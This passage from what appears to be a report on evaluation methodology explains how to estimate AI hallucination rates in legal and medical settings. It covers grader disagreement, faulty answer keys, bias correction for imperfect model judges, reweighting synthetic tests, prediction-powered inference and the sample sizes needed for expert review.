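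Legislation raises the same problem when one text depends on another. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from South Korean fire-safety law. Under one decree, a floor counts as "windowless" if its usable openings cover no more than a thirtieth of the floor area, but a separate decree on buildings sets out how to measure that area. A marker with only the first decree can't tell whether an answer used the right area. Searching the web may not help, because search engines often rank pages from before a 2022 reform above the current rules.

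Other legal questions have no settled answer. If two appeals courts disagree and the Supreme Court hasn't ruled, a lawyer elsewhere in the country may have no binding rule to follow. A good answer would explain the disagreement. An answer that presented one view as settled law would be wrong on that point, even if the Supreme Court later adopted that view. Markers need an instruction for such cases, or they will grade the same answer differently.

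### Why medical answers are hard to mark

Medical guidelines can conflict. A patient whose blood pressure measures 135/82 in a clinic has hypertension under American guidelines but not under European ones. Guidelines also change, so evaluators have to know which version is current.

The right advice often depends on facts that the question leaves out. For example, whether someone can safely take ibuprofen depends on their kidney health, what other drugs they take and whether they are pregnant. If the question mentions none of these, one doctor may accept "yes" as the answer for a typical adult, while another may call that answer dangerous.

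### How often experts agree

Evaluators can measure how reliable their grading is by having two people grade the same answers separately. In the Stanford legal study, one of three graders classed each response as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. A fourth, who had only the written instructions and had not seen the first grades, then regraded a random sample of 48 responses. The two grades matched for 41 of them, or 85.4%. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 73% to 93%.

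Two people who assigned grades at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the markers would agree if each had given the same grades in random order. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77, which implies chance agreement of about 37%. That kappa is good for legal marking and suggests that their instructions were clear.

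Physicians agreed less when they marked answers for HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether a response met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so they would have agreed in about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa therefore works out at only about 0.36.

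In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. This rate is slightly lower, but the kappa of 0.512 is higher because chance alone would have produced agreement on only about half the items.

High agreement can be misleading when hallucinations are rare. Suppose two doctors each flag 50 of 1,000 answers as hallucinations, but only 25 answers are on both lists. They agree on 95% of the answers, and both report a hallucination rate of 5%. Yet each doctor accepts half of the answers the other flagged, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.47. Even perfect agreement would not prove that they were right, since both might rely on the same outdated guideline.

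Differences in physicians' strictness explain little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in marks. Removing the marks of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information had a clearer effect. For some of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded whether the question lacked context or was ambiguous, and whether the medicine itself was uncertain. The table shows how often the markers disagreed.

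| Type of question | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |
| Uncertain medicine only | 13.4% |
| Neither | 13.2% |

Doctors can presumably agree that the evidence on a treatment is mixed, and then check whether the answer admits it. When a patient doesn't mention their age or their other drugs, each doctor has to guess these details. Still, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual doctors being inconsistent, which can't be measured in HealthBench because no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reexamined borderline biopsies repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases.

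Authentic questions often lack context, so evaluators are likely to mark answers to them less reliably than answers to tidy synthetic questions. Adding the missing facts could make the marks more consistent, but it would also make the questions less like the ones patients ask.

### Errors in the answer key

Many evaluators compare each answer with a reference answer instead of judging it from scratch. This works only if the reference answer is right. In the test of 50-state legal surveys, for example, government lawyers had missed some of the laws.

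Medical answer keys can be much worse. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 had extracted the facts from the notes, and scripts had calculated the reference scores. At least 27% of the 1,047 reference answers in the test set were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

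Ye and colleagues produced a new answer key with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had physicians work out 50 of the most disputed scores themselves. The physicians' scores matched the new key in 74% of cases and the original in 20%. Recent models appeared 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate when marked against the original key than against the new one. A model with a true error rate of 10% could therefore seem to err 26% to 33% of the time. The size of this effect is uncertain because the new key also came from a model and may inflate the scores of models that make the same mistakes.

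*ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about hospital records, had similar problems. An emergency physician reviewed 241 of its reference answers and rated 44% fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. The software used to create them had mixed up drugs given in hospital with those prescribed at discharge. It also tended to treat a "history of" a disease as meaning the patient no longer had it. When an automatic keyword scorer graded the tested model's answers, its grades matched the physician's in only 54.2% of cases.

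An incorrect answer key usually inflates the measured error rate, because evaluators mark correct answers as wrong. It can also hide hallucinations when the tested model makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the key.

### What the 968 legal claims show

In ClaimRAG-LAW, Das and colleagues used a program called RefChecker to break 152 reference answers into 968 claims, each consisting of a subject, a predicate and an object (for example, "Article 1", "aims to protect", "natural persons"). A legal expert who had already approved all 152 answers judged 838 of the claims (86.6%) correct, meaning that they were complete and made sense. The 130 rejected claims were therefore faulty extractions rather than false statements of law, so the result is not an error rate for legal answers.

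Faulty extractions can still distort a low hallucination rate. Das and colleagues tested legal systems with the same program and found claim-level rates of 1.5% on the GDPR and 1.2% on the civil code for BM25 with GPT-5. If 13% of claims are malformed and the checker flags one in ten of those as hallucinated, that alone adds 1.3 percentage points. The problem may be smaller, because they also report extraction accuracies of 98% and 98.7%, but those figures are based on totals of 461 and 390 claims, which do not add up to 968.

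The expert also compared the 838 usable claims with the passages of law behind them. The passages supported 579 claims, neither supported nor contradicted 228, and contradicted 31 (3.7%). A measure that counts every unsupported claim as a hallucination would give a rate of 31% for answers that a lawyer had approved. The contradictions arose either because the expert missed some errors when approving the answers or because RefChecker changed the meaning of some sentences when it split them up.

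RefChecker checked the same claims and was poor at identifying contradictions. Its published accuracy figures imply that it labelled about 71 claims as contradictory, including only nine of the 31 that the expert had labelled that way. It would therefore have reported a contradiction rate of 8.5% instead of 3.7%. A difference of one or two percentage points between legal systems means little when the checker makes errors this large.

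### Correcting the rate from an imperfect judge

Evaluators can sometimes correct an overall rate even when they can't correct each verdict. They need two facts about the judge, which may be a person or a model. Its sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. The observed rate is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

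Suppose a medical assistant hallucinates in 5% of 10,000 answers, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The judge flags 400 of the 500 hallucinated answers and 475 of the 9,500 sound ones. The observed hallucination rate is 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged answers are sound.

The same judge distorts other rates differently.

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
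| 1% | 5.75% |
| 5% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

This judge overstates hallucination rates below 20% and understates those above. If a system hallucinates on 40% of a difficult synthetic set and 5% of real questions, the true rates differ by a factor of eight, but the observed rates differ by a factor of only four. The judge also understates improvement. If a developer cut the true rate by 80%, from 5% to 1%, the observed rate would fall by only 34%.

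In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening. It rearranges the equation above:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the medical assistant, this gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 ÷ 0.75 = 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for model judges. Its version of the formula estimates the share of correct answers, so sensitivity and specificity swap places.

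Evaluators have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts on a calibration set, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the calibration set has 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers, and the judge then marks 2,000 new ones. The simplest form of Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 11% around the corrected 5%. With 1,000 sound answers instead of 100, the interval narrows to about 2.6% to 7.4%. The number of sound answers matters most here because nearly all of the new answers are sound, so a small error in the specificity has a large effect.

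Even then, the judge may not be worth using. If the experts instead marked 1,100 randomly chosen answers themselves, the interval would run from about 3.7% to 6.3%, assuming they made no mistakes.

### When the correction fails

The correction can give impossible results at low rates. If the judge in the example flagged only 3% of answers, the formula would give a hallucination rate of −2.7%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the method to count similar comments in scientific reviews, set such results to zero. For a medical assistant, such a zero would mean only that the judge could not distinguish the true rate from zero.

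A judge that misses most errors causes the opposite problem, an estimate that is too low. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in software agents that handle customer transactions. With a sensitivity that low, an observed rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. The paper treats this range as a rough illustration because it measured sensitivity for kinds of failure, not for individual replies. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a true rate from that result.

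The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on the calibration answers and the new ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with exam questions. It scored judges by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one subject, using a single calibration for both models made the more accurate model look worse, with a confidence interval that appeared to rule out the truth.

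Evaluators take the same risk if they calibrate a judge on synthetic questions and use it on real ones. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if hallucinations are more or less common in the real set, as long as the judge's accuracy depends only on whether an answer is right. But real questions may be harder to judge. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 80% on both sets, but its specificity falls from 95% on synthetic questions to 90% on real ones. If the true hallucination rate is 5%, the judge will flag 13.5% of the real answers, and the old calibration will lower this only to 11.3%.

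### How well model judges do in law and medicine

Recent evidence on using models to judge legal answers is mixed. Chae and colleagues report 88.3% agreement between a model judge and humans on answers about fire-safety law, but the judge marked 37.9% of the answers wrong, while the humans marked 28.0% wrong. If every answer was either right or wrong, the judge missed about 3% of the wrong answers and marked 15% of the right ones wrong. On a service with a true error rate of 3%, the same judge would mark about 17% of answers wrong.

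*AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model judge with four legal experts on 50 computer-written appeal judgments. Kappa was 0.452 on the one categorical question, and correlations for the other qualities ranged from 0.453 to 0.770. The paper calls this agreement robust, but a judge with a kappa of 0.452 could badly misestimate a hallucination rate of a few per cent. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. A model judge's marks differed substantially from those of human assessors, who found "cardinal errors" in the written answers.

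Model judges look better in medicine, partly because physicians agree so little with one another. HealthBench compares verdicts using macro F1, which gives equal weight to the criteria an answer met and those it missed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's original judge, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for another model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for physicians compared with each other. On 52 of the original English cases, *JHealthBench-L* reports 0.667 to 0.674 for model judges and 0.728 for physicians.

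A model judge can therefore replace a physician on HealthBench with little loss of consistency. But a judge that disagrees with physicians as often as they disagree with each other is still too unreliable to measure a 3% hallucination rate.

Changing the judge can also change a model's score. When *MeditronFO* used Gemma to mark the model gpt-oss-120b, the score was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's score for the same model on one part of HealthBench, but higher on the full benchmark and on HealthBench Hard. No single adjustment would convert one judge's scores into the other's, so *MeditronFO* compared models only when the same judge had marked them.

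### Questions that nobody can mark

Generated tests such as ClaimRAG-LAW contain few questions without a known answer. Chae and colleagues likewise generated questions from pairs of linked legal documents and discarded 58 that could not be answered even with both documents.

Recorded questions can have the same bias. Chae and colleagues also collected 876 authentic questions from a South Korean government website. Officials at the National Fire Agency had answered all of them with references to the law. If an evaluator keeps only questions with an official answer, the set will leave out the ones that officials couldn't answer.

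An evaluator who keeps the questions that nobody can mark can at least calculate a range for the overall error rate. Let u be the share of these questions and e the error rate on the rest. The overall rate is between (1 − u)e, if every unmarkable answer is correct, and (1 − u)e + u, if every one is wrong.

Suppose evaluators cannot mark the answers to 30% of a law firm's questions, and the assistant errs on 10% of the others. The overall error rate is then between 7% and 37%. Collecting more questions of the same kind will not narrow this range, because its width equals the share of answers they cannot mark. In a set like the Warsaw students' questions, where 49% had no matching page, an error rate of 10% on the rest would leave a range of 5% to 54%.

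Evaluators can narrow the range by assuming limits on the error rate for unmarkable questions. If experts estimate that the assistant errs on between 10% and 30% of the firm's unmarkable questions, the overall error rate would be between 10% and 16%. The true rate could lie outside this range if the experts are wrong, so a report should also give the wider range.

Partial checks reduce the guesswork. A lawyer who can't settle a question can still check whether the cited cases exist, whether the answer describes them correctly and whether it mentions that courts disagree. If these checks find hallucinations in a fifth of the answers that couldn't be marked, the lower limit on the hallucination rate rises from 7% to 13%.

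### Panels and separate reporting

Using several experts can greatly reduce marking errors. Suppose three doctors each have the 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity from the earlier example, and an answer counts as hallucinated if at least two of them flag it. If their mistakes are independent, the panel's sensitivity is about 90% and its specificity is over 99%. A true rate of 5% would then be measured as 5.2% instead of 8.75%. But if all three misunderstand the same guideline, the panel does no better than one doctor.

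Panels are expensive, so evaluators often use them only to check a model judge. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians marked responses to 159 items without seeing one another's marks or the model's. The researchers measured each physician's accuracy against the marks of the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. The model judge could pass if the 95% confidence interval around its score included the physicians' average. Smaller studies have wider intervals, which makes it easier for a poor judge to pass.

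Graded labels can show how serious errors are. A marker might class a wrong dose as major and a wrong publication year as minor, and a breakdown by severity is more useful to a hospital than a single hallucination rate. But markers then have to agree on severity, and anyone who wants a single rate must still decide which grades count toward it.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting results separately for cases where experts agree and cases where they don't. If a panel unanimously fails 3% of answers and splits on another 7%, reporting both figures shows readers that the rate might be anywhere from 3% to 10%. A vendor could still advertise only the 3%. The contested share also depends on the size of the panel, since five doctors are more likely to split than two.

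### Checking only citations

Checking only citations avoids most disputes, but it can rate a model very differently than expert scoring does. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had three models write 63 essays each. Seven legal experts scored the essays out of 100. A law graduate separately checked every mention of a law or precedent and marked the mention false if it did not match a real law or precedent or if it misstated what the source says.

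| Model | Average expert score | Laws and precedents mentioned | False mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.9 | 1,807 | 29.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.9 | 801 | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 16.9 | 408 | 11.0% |

A buyer who looked only at citations would have preferred GPT-4o, which had the lowest share of false ones, but the experts gave its essays by far the lowest score. The other two models, o3 and Claude, had the same average score, although o3's citations were false more than twice as often as Claude's. The experts also assessed reasoning and structure, so their scores are not error rates.

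The rate of false citations also depends on the type of source. Across all three models, 66.9% of the precedents were false but only 14.8% of the laws, so a model could lower its overall rate by citing fewer precedents. A citation check also misses false statements that have no citation, and many answers to patients' questions cite nothing.

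## How can a small sample of real questions correct a synthetic estimate?

Marking every answer correctly still gives the wrong hallucination rate if the test questions differ from the ones people ask. A law firm or hospital that can see some of its users' questions can correct for this. The simplest correction only requires sorting the questions by type, while better ones require experts to mark some of the answers.

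### Reweighting by question type

Suppose a vendor tests a legal research tool on 300 synthetic questions, 100 of each of three types. The tool hallucinates on 5% of the routine questions, 30% of the jurisdiction-specific ones and 40% of the false-premise ones, so its overall rate is 25%. A law firm that uses the tool then draws 200 questions at random from its own logs and sorts them. It finds that 80% are routine, 15% are jurisdiction-specific and 5% have a false premise. Using these shares as weights gives

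0.80 × 5% + 0.15 × 30% + 0.05 × 40% = 10.5%

Statisticians call this post-stratification. The firm's estimate is less than half the vendor's, although the firm has not marked any answers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5% to 14.5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the routine questions, because they get most of the weight and the vendor tested only 100 of them.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a study of machine translations from Pali, shows how much reweighting can change an estimated error rate. A panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of 3,000 translated items, but the sample deliberately overrepresented high-risk items. The major error rate was 28.0% among the 500 riskiest items and between 1.4% and 4.6% in the other risk groups. Weighting each group by its share of the full collection lowered the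 estimate to 2.9%.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) applied the same correction to benchmark prompts rewritten in different styles. Some prompts produced no usable rewrite, which could leave the new set with too few hard questions. The researchers therefore weighted the results to match the original mix of difficulty.

Reweighting can also raise an estimate. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats an AI system's knowledge as points along a line, with the system less reliable in the gaps between them. If half the gaps are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But a user who lands at a random spot in a gap has an 80% chance of being in a long one, so the average gap users encounter is 6.8 metres. The model is theoretical, but it explains how a test that counts every gap equally could understate the errors users encounter. Gans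 also proposes weighting an AI system's score in each domain by that domain's share of logged use.

### When real questions are harder

The law firm's 10.5% is valid only if synthetic and real questions of the same type are equally hard for the tool. If the firm's lawyers often leave out the jurisdiction, and the tool hallucinates on 12% of their routine questions, the true overall rate is

0.80 × 12% + 0.15 × 30% + 0.05 × 40% = 16.1%

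The vendor's estimate of 25% was too high, and the reweighted estimate of 10.5% is too low. The firm could not tell this from the shares or the synthetic results.

Kucia and Gawlik saw a difference of this kind in their search results, which were worse on the Warsaw students' questions even within most topics.

The firm can check the vendor's 5% figure by having lawyers mark the answers to 100 real routine questions. If 12 answers contain hallucinations, the 95% interval is about 7% to 20%, which excludes 5%. The firm could then divide routine questions into those that name a jurisdiction and those that don't, but it would need synthetic questions for each type and an estimate of each type's share of real use.

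The firm should also update the shares from time to time, because the prompts people send to a model can change after its release. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examines this shift.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is a more general form of the same correction. It gives each synthetic question a weight:

weight = how common such questions are in real use ÷ how common they are in the synthetic set

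The estimated hallucination rate is the average of weight × result, where the result is 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a sound one. In the law firm's example, each routine question has a weight of 0.80 ÷ 0.333, or 2.4. Jurisdiction-specific questions have a weight of 0.45 and false-premise questions 0.15. The estimate is again 10.5%.

An evaluator doesn't need to sort questions into a few types, because a statistical model can estimate from a question's wording how typical it is of the synthetic set and of the real one. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Importance Sampling is All You Need* to predict how well four CodeLlama models would do on a new coding benchmark from their results on an existing one. Across nine benchmarks, the average error in predicted correctness scores was 1.1%. This is encouraging, but coding benchmarks probably resemble one another more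 than synthetic legal questions resemble the ones a busy lawyer asks.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. Suppose one-line questions make up 30% of real use but only 1% of a 300-question synthetic set. Each of the three one-line questions then has a weight of 30, and a single hallucination among them raises the estimated rate by 10 percentage points. Shi and colleagues cap extreme weights to prevent this. Capping steadies the estimate but biases it, because the one-line questions then count for less than their real share.

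Reweighting can't correct for a kind of question that the synthetic set lacks, because the formula would divide by zero. In the Warsaw study, 7.5% of the students' questions were about the academic calendar, and none of the generated ones were. If the law firm's synthetic set also missed 7.5% of real questions, and the hallucination rate on the rest was 10.5%, the firm's overall rate could be anywhere from 9.7% to 17.2%.

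Making one of these assumptions more plausible makes the other less so. If an evaluator sorts questions into broad types such as "routine", the synthetic set will probably cover every type, but the real questions within a type may be harder than the synthetic ones. Very detailed descriptions make matching questions about equally hard, but leave many real questions without a match. An evaluator can't fully avoid this trade-off by describing questions better.

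### Correcting a judge with prediction-powered inference

An organisation with access to its logs can avoid both assumptions by working with real questions directly. Marking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so it may use a model judge for most of them and experts for a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine the two. Their method, known as PPI, uses the experts' marks to measure the judge's average error and then subtracts it:

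estimate = judge's average on many answers + average of (expert − judge) on a small random sample

Each verdict is 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a sound answer. Suppose a judge flags 8.75% of 10,000 logged answers from a hospital's medical assistant. Experts mark another 400 answers, drawn at random from the same logs, and find hallucinations in 20 (5.0%). The judge flags 34 of those 400 (8.5%). The estimate is

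8.75% + (5.0% − 8.5%) = 5.25%

The method works even if the judge is inaccurate or makes different kinds of mistakes on different kinds of question, as long as the marked answers are a random sample of the answers the hospital wants to know about. If doctors mark only the short answers, or only the ones the judge flagged, the average difference may be wrong for the rest. PPI also treats the experts' marks as correct, so it reproduces any mistakes they share.

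The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (expert − judge) ÷ n + variance of judge's verdicts ÷ N)

where n is the number of answers the experts marked and N is the number that only the judge marked. With N at 10,000, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 expert marks.

Suppose 16 of the judge's 34 flags were right and 18 were wrong, and that it missed four hallucinations. The judge then disagreed with the experts on 22 answers, more than the 20 that were hallucinated. As a result, the difference between the experts' and the judge's marks varies slightly more than the experts' marks themselves, so PPI gives a wider interval than using the experts' marks alone.

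*PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem by giving the judge less influence:

estimate = experts' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on many answers − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original PPI estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value for these figures is about 0.44. The table compares the results.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
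| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 8.75% | 8.2% to 9.3% |
| Experts alone, 400 answers | 5.0% | 2.9% to 7.1% |
| PPI | 5.25% | 2.9% to 7.6% |
| PPI++ | 5.1% | 3.4% to 6.9% |

The judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval, and that interval excludes every other estimate in the table. PPI++ is more precise than the experts alone, with about the precision that 600 expert marks would give. Using the judge therefore saves the hospital about 200 expert marks, which may or may not justify the work of setting it up.

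The better the predictions, the fewer human labels PPI needs. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on scientific data for which they already had the correct labels. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, PPI needed 189 human labels and the usual method needed 449. The saving was proportionally much smaller in a study of income and health insurance, where PPI needed 5,569 labels instead of 6,653. In every test, treating the predictions as correct produced an interval that missed the true value.

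### Recent uses in model evaluation

Several groups have applied PPI to language models since the start of 2026. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that PPI gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. On the hospital's figures, the Rogan–Gladen interval would be about ±3 percentage points, compared with ±2.3 for PPI.

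Fiedler found that PPI++ is also more reliable when the judge is poor. In simulations that compared two models, its intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should, even when the judge was much more accurate on one model than on the other. However, PPI++ requires experts to mark a separate sample of answers from each model.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses PPI to assess automatic metrics by how much human marking they save. A hospital could use this test to choose between automatic judges, because two judges with the same overall accuracy may save very different amounts of marking.

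*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) offers free software for these corrections. By its rules of thumb, a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts' is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The hospital's judge, at about 0.35, falls between the two.

The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with experts. In Arawjo's simulations, ordinary statistical tests on a judge's uncorrected ratings often showed differences that didn't exist. With ratings on a scale of one to five, this risk was highest when a common measure of agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, better agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it.

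The software reports results only with at least 15 expert marks, but a hospital measuring hallucinations needs many more. If 5% of answers are hallucinated, a random sample of 15 has a 46% chance of containing none.

### Combining synthetic results with marked real answers

PPI can't make synthetic questions representative. If a judge marked 10,000 answers to the vendor's synthetic questions and experts marked 400 more, PPI would give a good estimate of the hallucination rate on those questions. With equal shares of the three question types, that rate would still be about 25%.

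However, the formula works with any prediction, not only a judge's verdict. For each logged question, the law firm could use the synthetic hallucination rate for that question type (5%, 30% or 40%) as the prediction. The average prediction over the firm's logs is 10.5%. Suppose lawyers then mark 400 randomly chosen real answers and find hallucinations in 64 (16%), while the average prediction for those 400 is also 10.5%. The correction adds the 5.5-point difference, which raises the estimate to 16%.

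This corrects the error caused by the harder routine questions, but the estimate depends almost entirely on the 400 marked answers. Those answers alone would also give 16%, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Adding the synthetic results narrows the margin only to about 3.5 points, because a question's type only weakly predicts whether a particular answer is wrong.

Synthetic questions can help more with rare question types. Only about 20 of the 400 real questions would have a false premise, so the vendor's 100 synthetic ones would measure the error rate on that type more precisely, if they are as hard as the real ones.

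### How many real questions to mark

For a simple random sample, the number of answers that experts need to mark is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected hallucination rate and d is the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence.

| Expected rate | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 456 | 1,825 |
| 10% | 864 | 3,457 |
| 20% | 1,537 | 6,147 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many answers. If a lawyer takes 15 minutes to check each one, 456 answers take 114 hours, and having a second lawyer check them all doubles that.

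These numbers apply if the questions are independent. But a lawyer may have a habit, such as leaving out the state, that makes the tool fail on several of their questions. If each lawyer contributes four questions and the results for questions from the same lawyer have a correlation of 0.1, the firm needs 30% more questions, or about 593 instead of 456.

The usual formula for a confidence interval can also give impossible values in small samples. If lawyers find two hallucinations in 40 answers, it gives a range of −1.8% to 11.8%. For yes-or-no results like these, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, which runs from 1.4% to 16.5%.

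When experts check n answers and find no hallucinations, they can use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the true hallucination rate at about 3 ÷ n. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. For 300 answers, the limit is about 1%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require this calculation for side effects that did not appear in trials. Sheahan and Carroll apply the same reasoning to chatbot misbehaviour. A fault with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

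The limit applies only to questions of the same kinds, and in the same proportions, as those in the sample. If 15 of the 300 questions had a false premise, the hallucination rate on those could still be as high as 18%. The limit is also valid only if the experts catch every hallucination. If they catch 80%, the overall limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

### Why more synthetic questions don't remove the bias

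Synthetic questions are so cheap that a vendor might try to make up for their faults by writing more. An estimate's typical error has two parts:

typical error² = bias² + sampling error²

Writing more synthetic questions reduces only the sampling error. The vendor's 25% has a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points with 300 questions and about half a point with 30,000, but the true rate at the law firm is still 16.1%.

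The reweighted 10.5% is closer but still 5.6 points too low. A random sample of 43 real questions, marked correctly, would have a typical error of the same size. With more than 43, the firm's own sample is likely to be more accurate than the reweighted estimate, however many synthetic questions the vendor writes.

Pollsters have had the same problem on a much larger scale. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that a survey with about 250,000 responses a week estimated COVID-19 vaccination no more accurately than a random sample of 10 people would. The survey's designers replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They agreed that it overestimated vaccination and that size doesn't guarantee accuracy, but argued that no single number can measure a survey's suitability for every purpose.

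In the Warsaw study, generating another thousand questions would not have brought the test closer to what students ask. A random sample of 165 generated questions already covered 93% of the topics in the full set of 1,851, and Kucia and Gawlik found that adding questions beyond that mainly brought in more documents. The generated questions came from 165 different sources, while the students' answerable questions needed only 53, and a quarter of those student questions concerned the university's academic calendar page.

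### Getting access to confidential questions

All these corrections need real questions, and in law and medicine those are usually confidential. A lawyer's question may reveal a client's secrets or a planned argument, and showing it to outsiders can put legal privilege at risk. A patient's question that mentions a rare disease and a small town may identify the patient even without a name.

The most reliable solution is to mark the answers inside the organisation. An auditor picks log entries by random number, the firm's own lawyers or the hospital's own doctors mark them, and the organisation releases only the totals. Physicians reviewed AI advice at Penda's clinics in a similar way, working from patients' notes. AI companies can do this too. Sheahan and Carroll published only overall rates and comparisons from OpenAI's private conversations. Replaying logged conversations with a new model,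 as Williams and colleagues did, also keeps the questions in-house.

Internal audits require trust, because an organisation could quietly replace embarrassing entries. This is harder to do if the auditor chooses the entries and watches some of the marking. The organisation should also publish its definition of hallucination and the number of answers it could not mark, neither of which reveals anything about a client.

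Another option is to ask users for permission, as WildChat did. But people may be less willing to share sensitive conversations, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. Suppose 40% of a hospital's patients agree to share their questions and the assistant hallucinates on 5% of those. If it hallucinates on 10% of the questions from everyone else, the true rate is 8%. Collecting more questions from willing patients would still give an estimate near 5%. But the hospital could compare the topics in the shared questions with those in all its logs and reweight the shared questions if the topics differ.

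A survey can collect questions before a tool has any users. Kucia and Gawlik chose one for that reason, and because the operators of existing chatbots rarely publish logs that link questions to the right sources. Surveys are better at revealing missing topics and unfamiliar wording than at measuring how common each question is. People may not remember their most ordinary questions, and Kucia and Gawlik removed duplicates, which discards information about how often students ask the same thing. A firm could ask its lawyers to write down their next five research questions, with client details changed, although they may word the questions more carefully if they know someone will read them.

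Vendors could also help outsiders without disclosing any questions. If Thomson Reuters published the share of Westlaw questions that fall into each category of the Stanford study, anyone could reweight the study's results. The company could show whether customers' questions are as hard as the researchers' by grading the answers to a random sample from each category and publishing the number of hallucinations.
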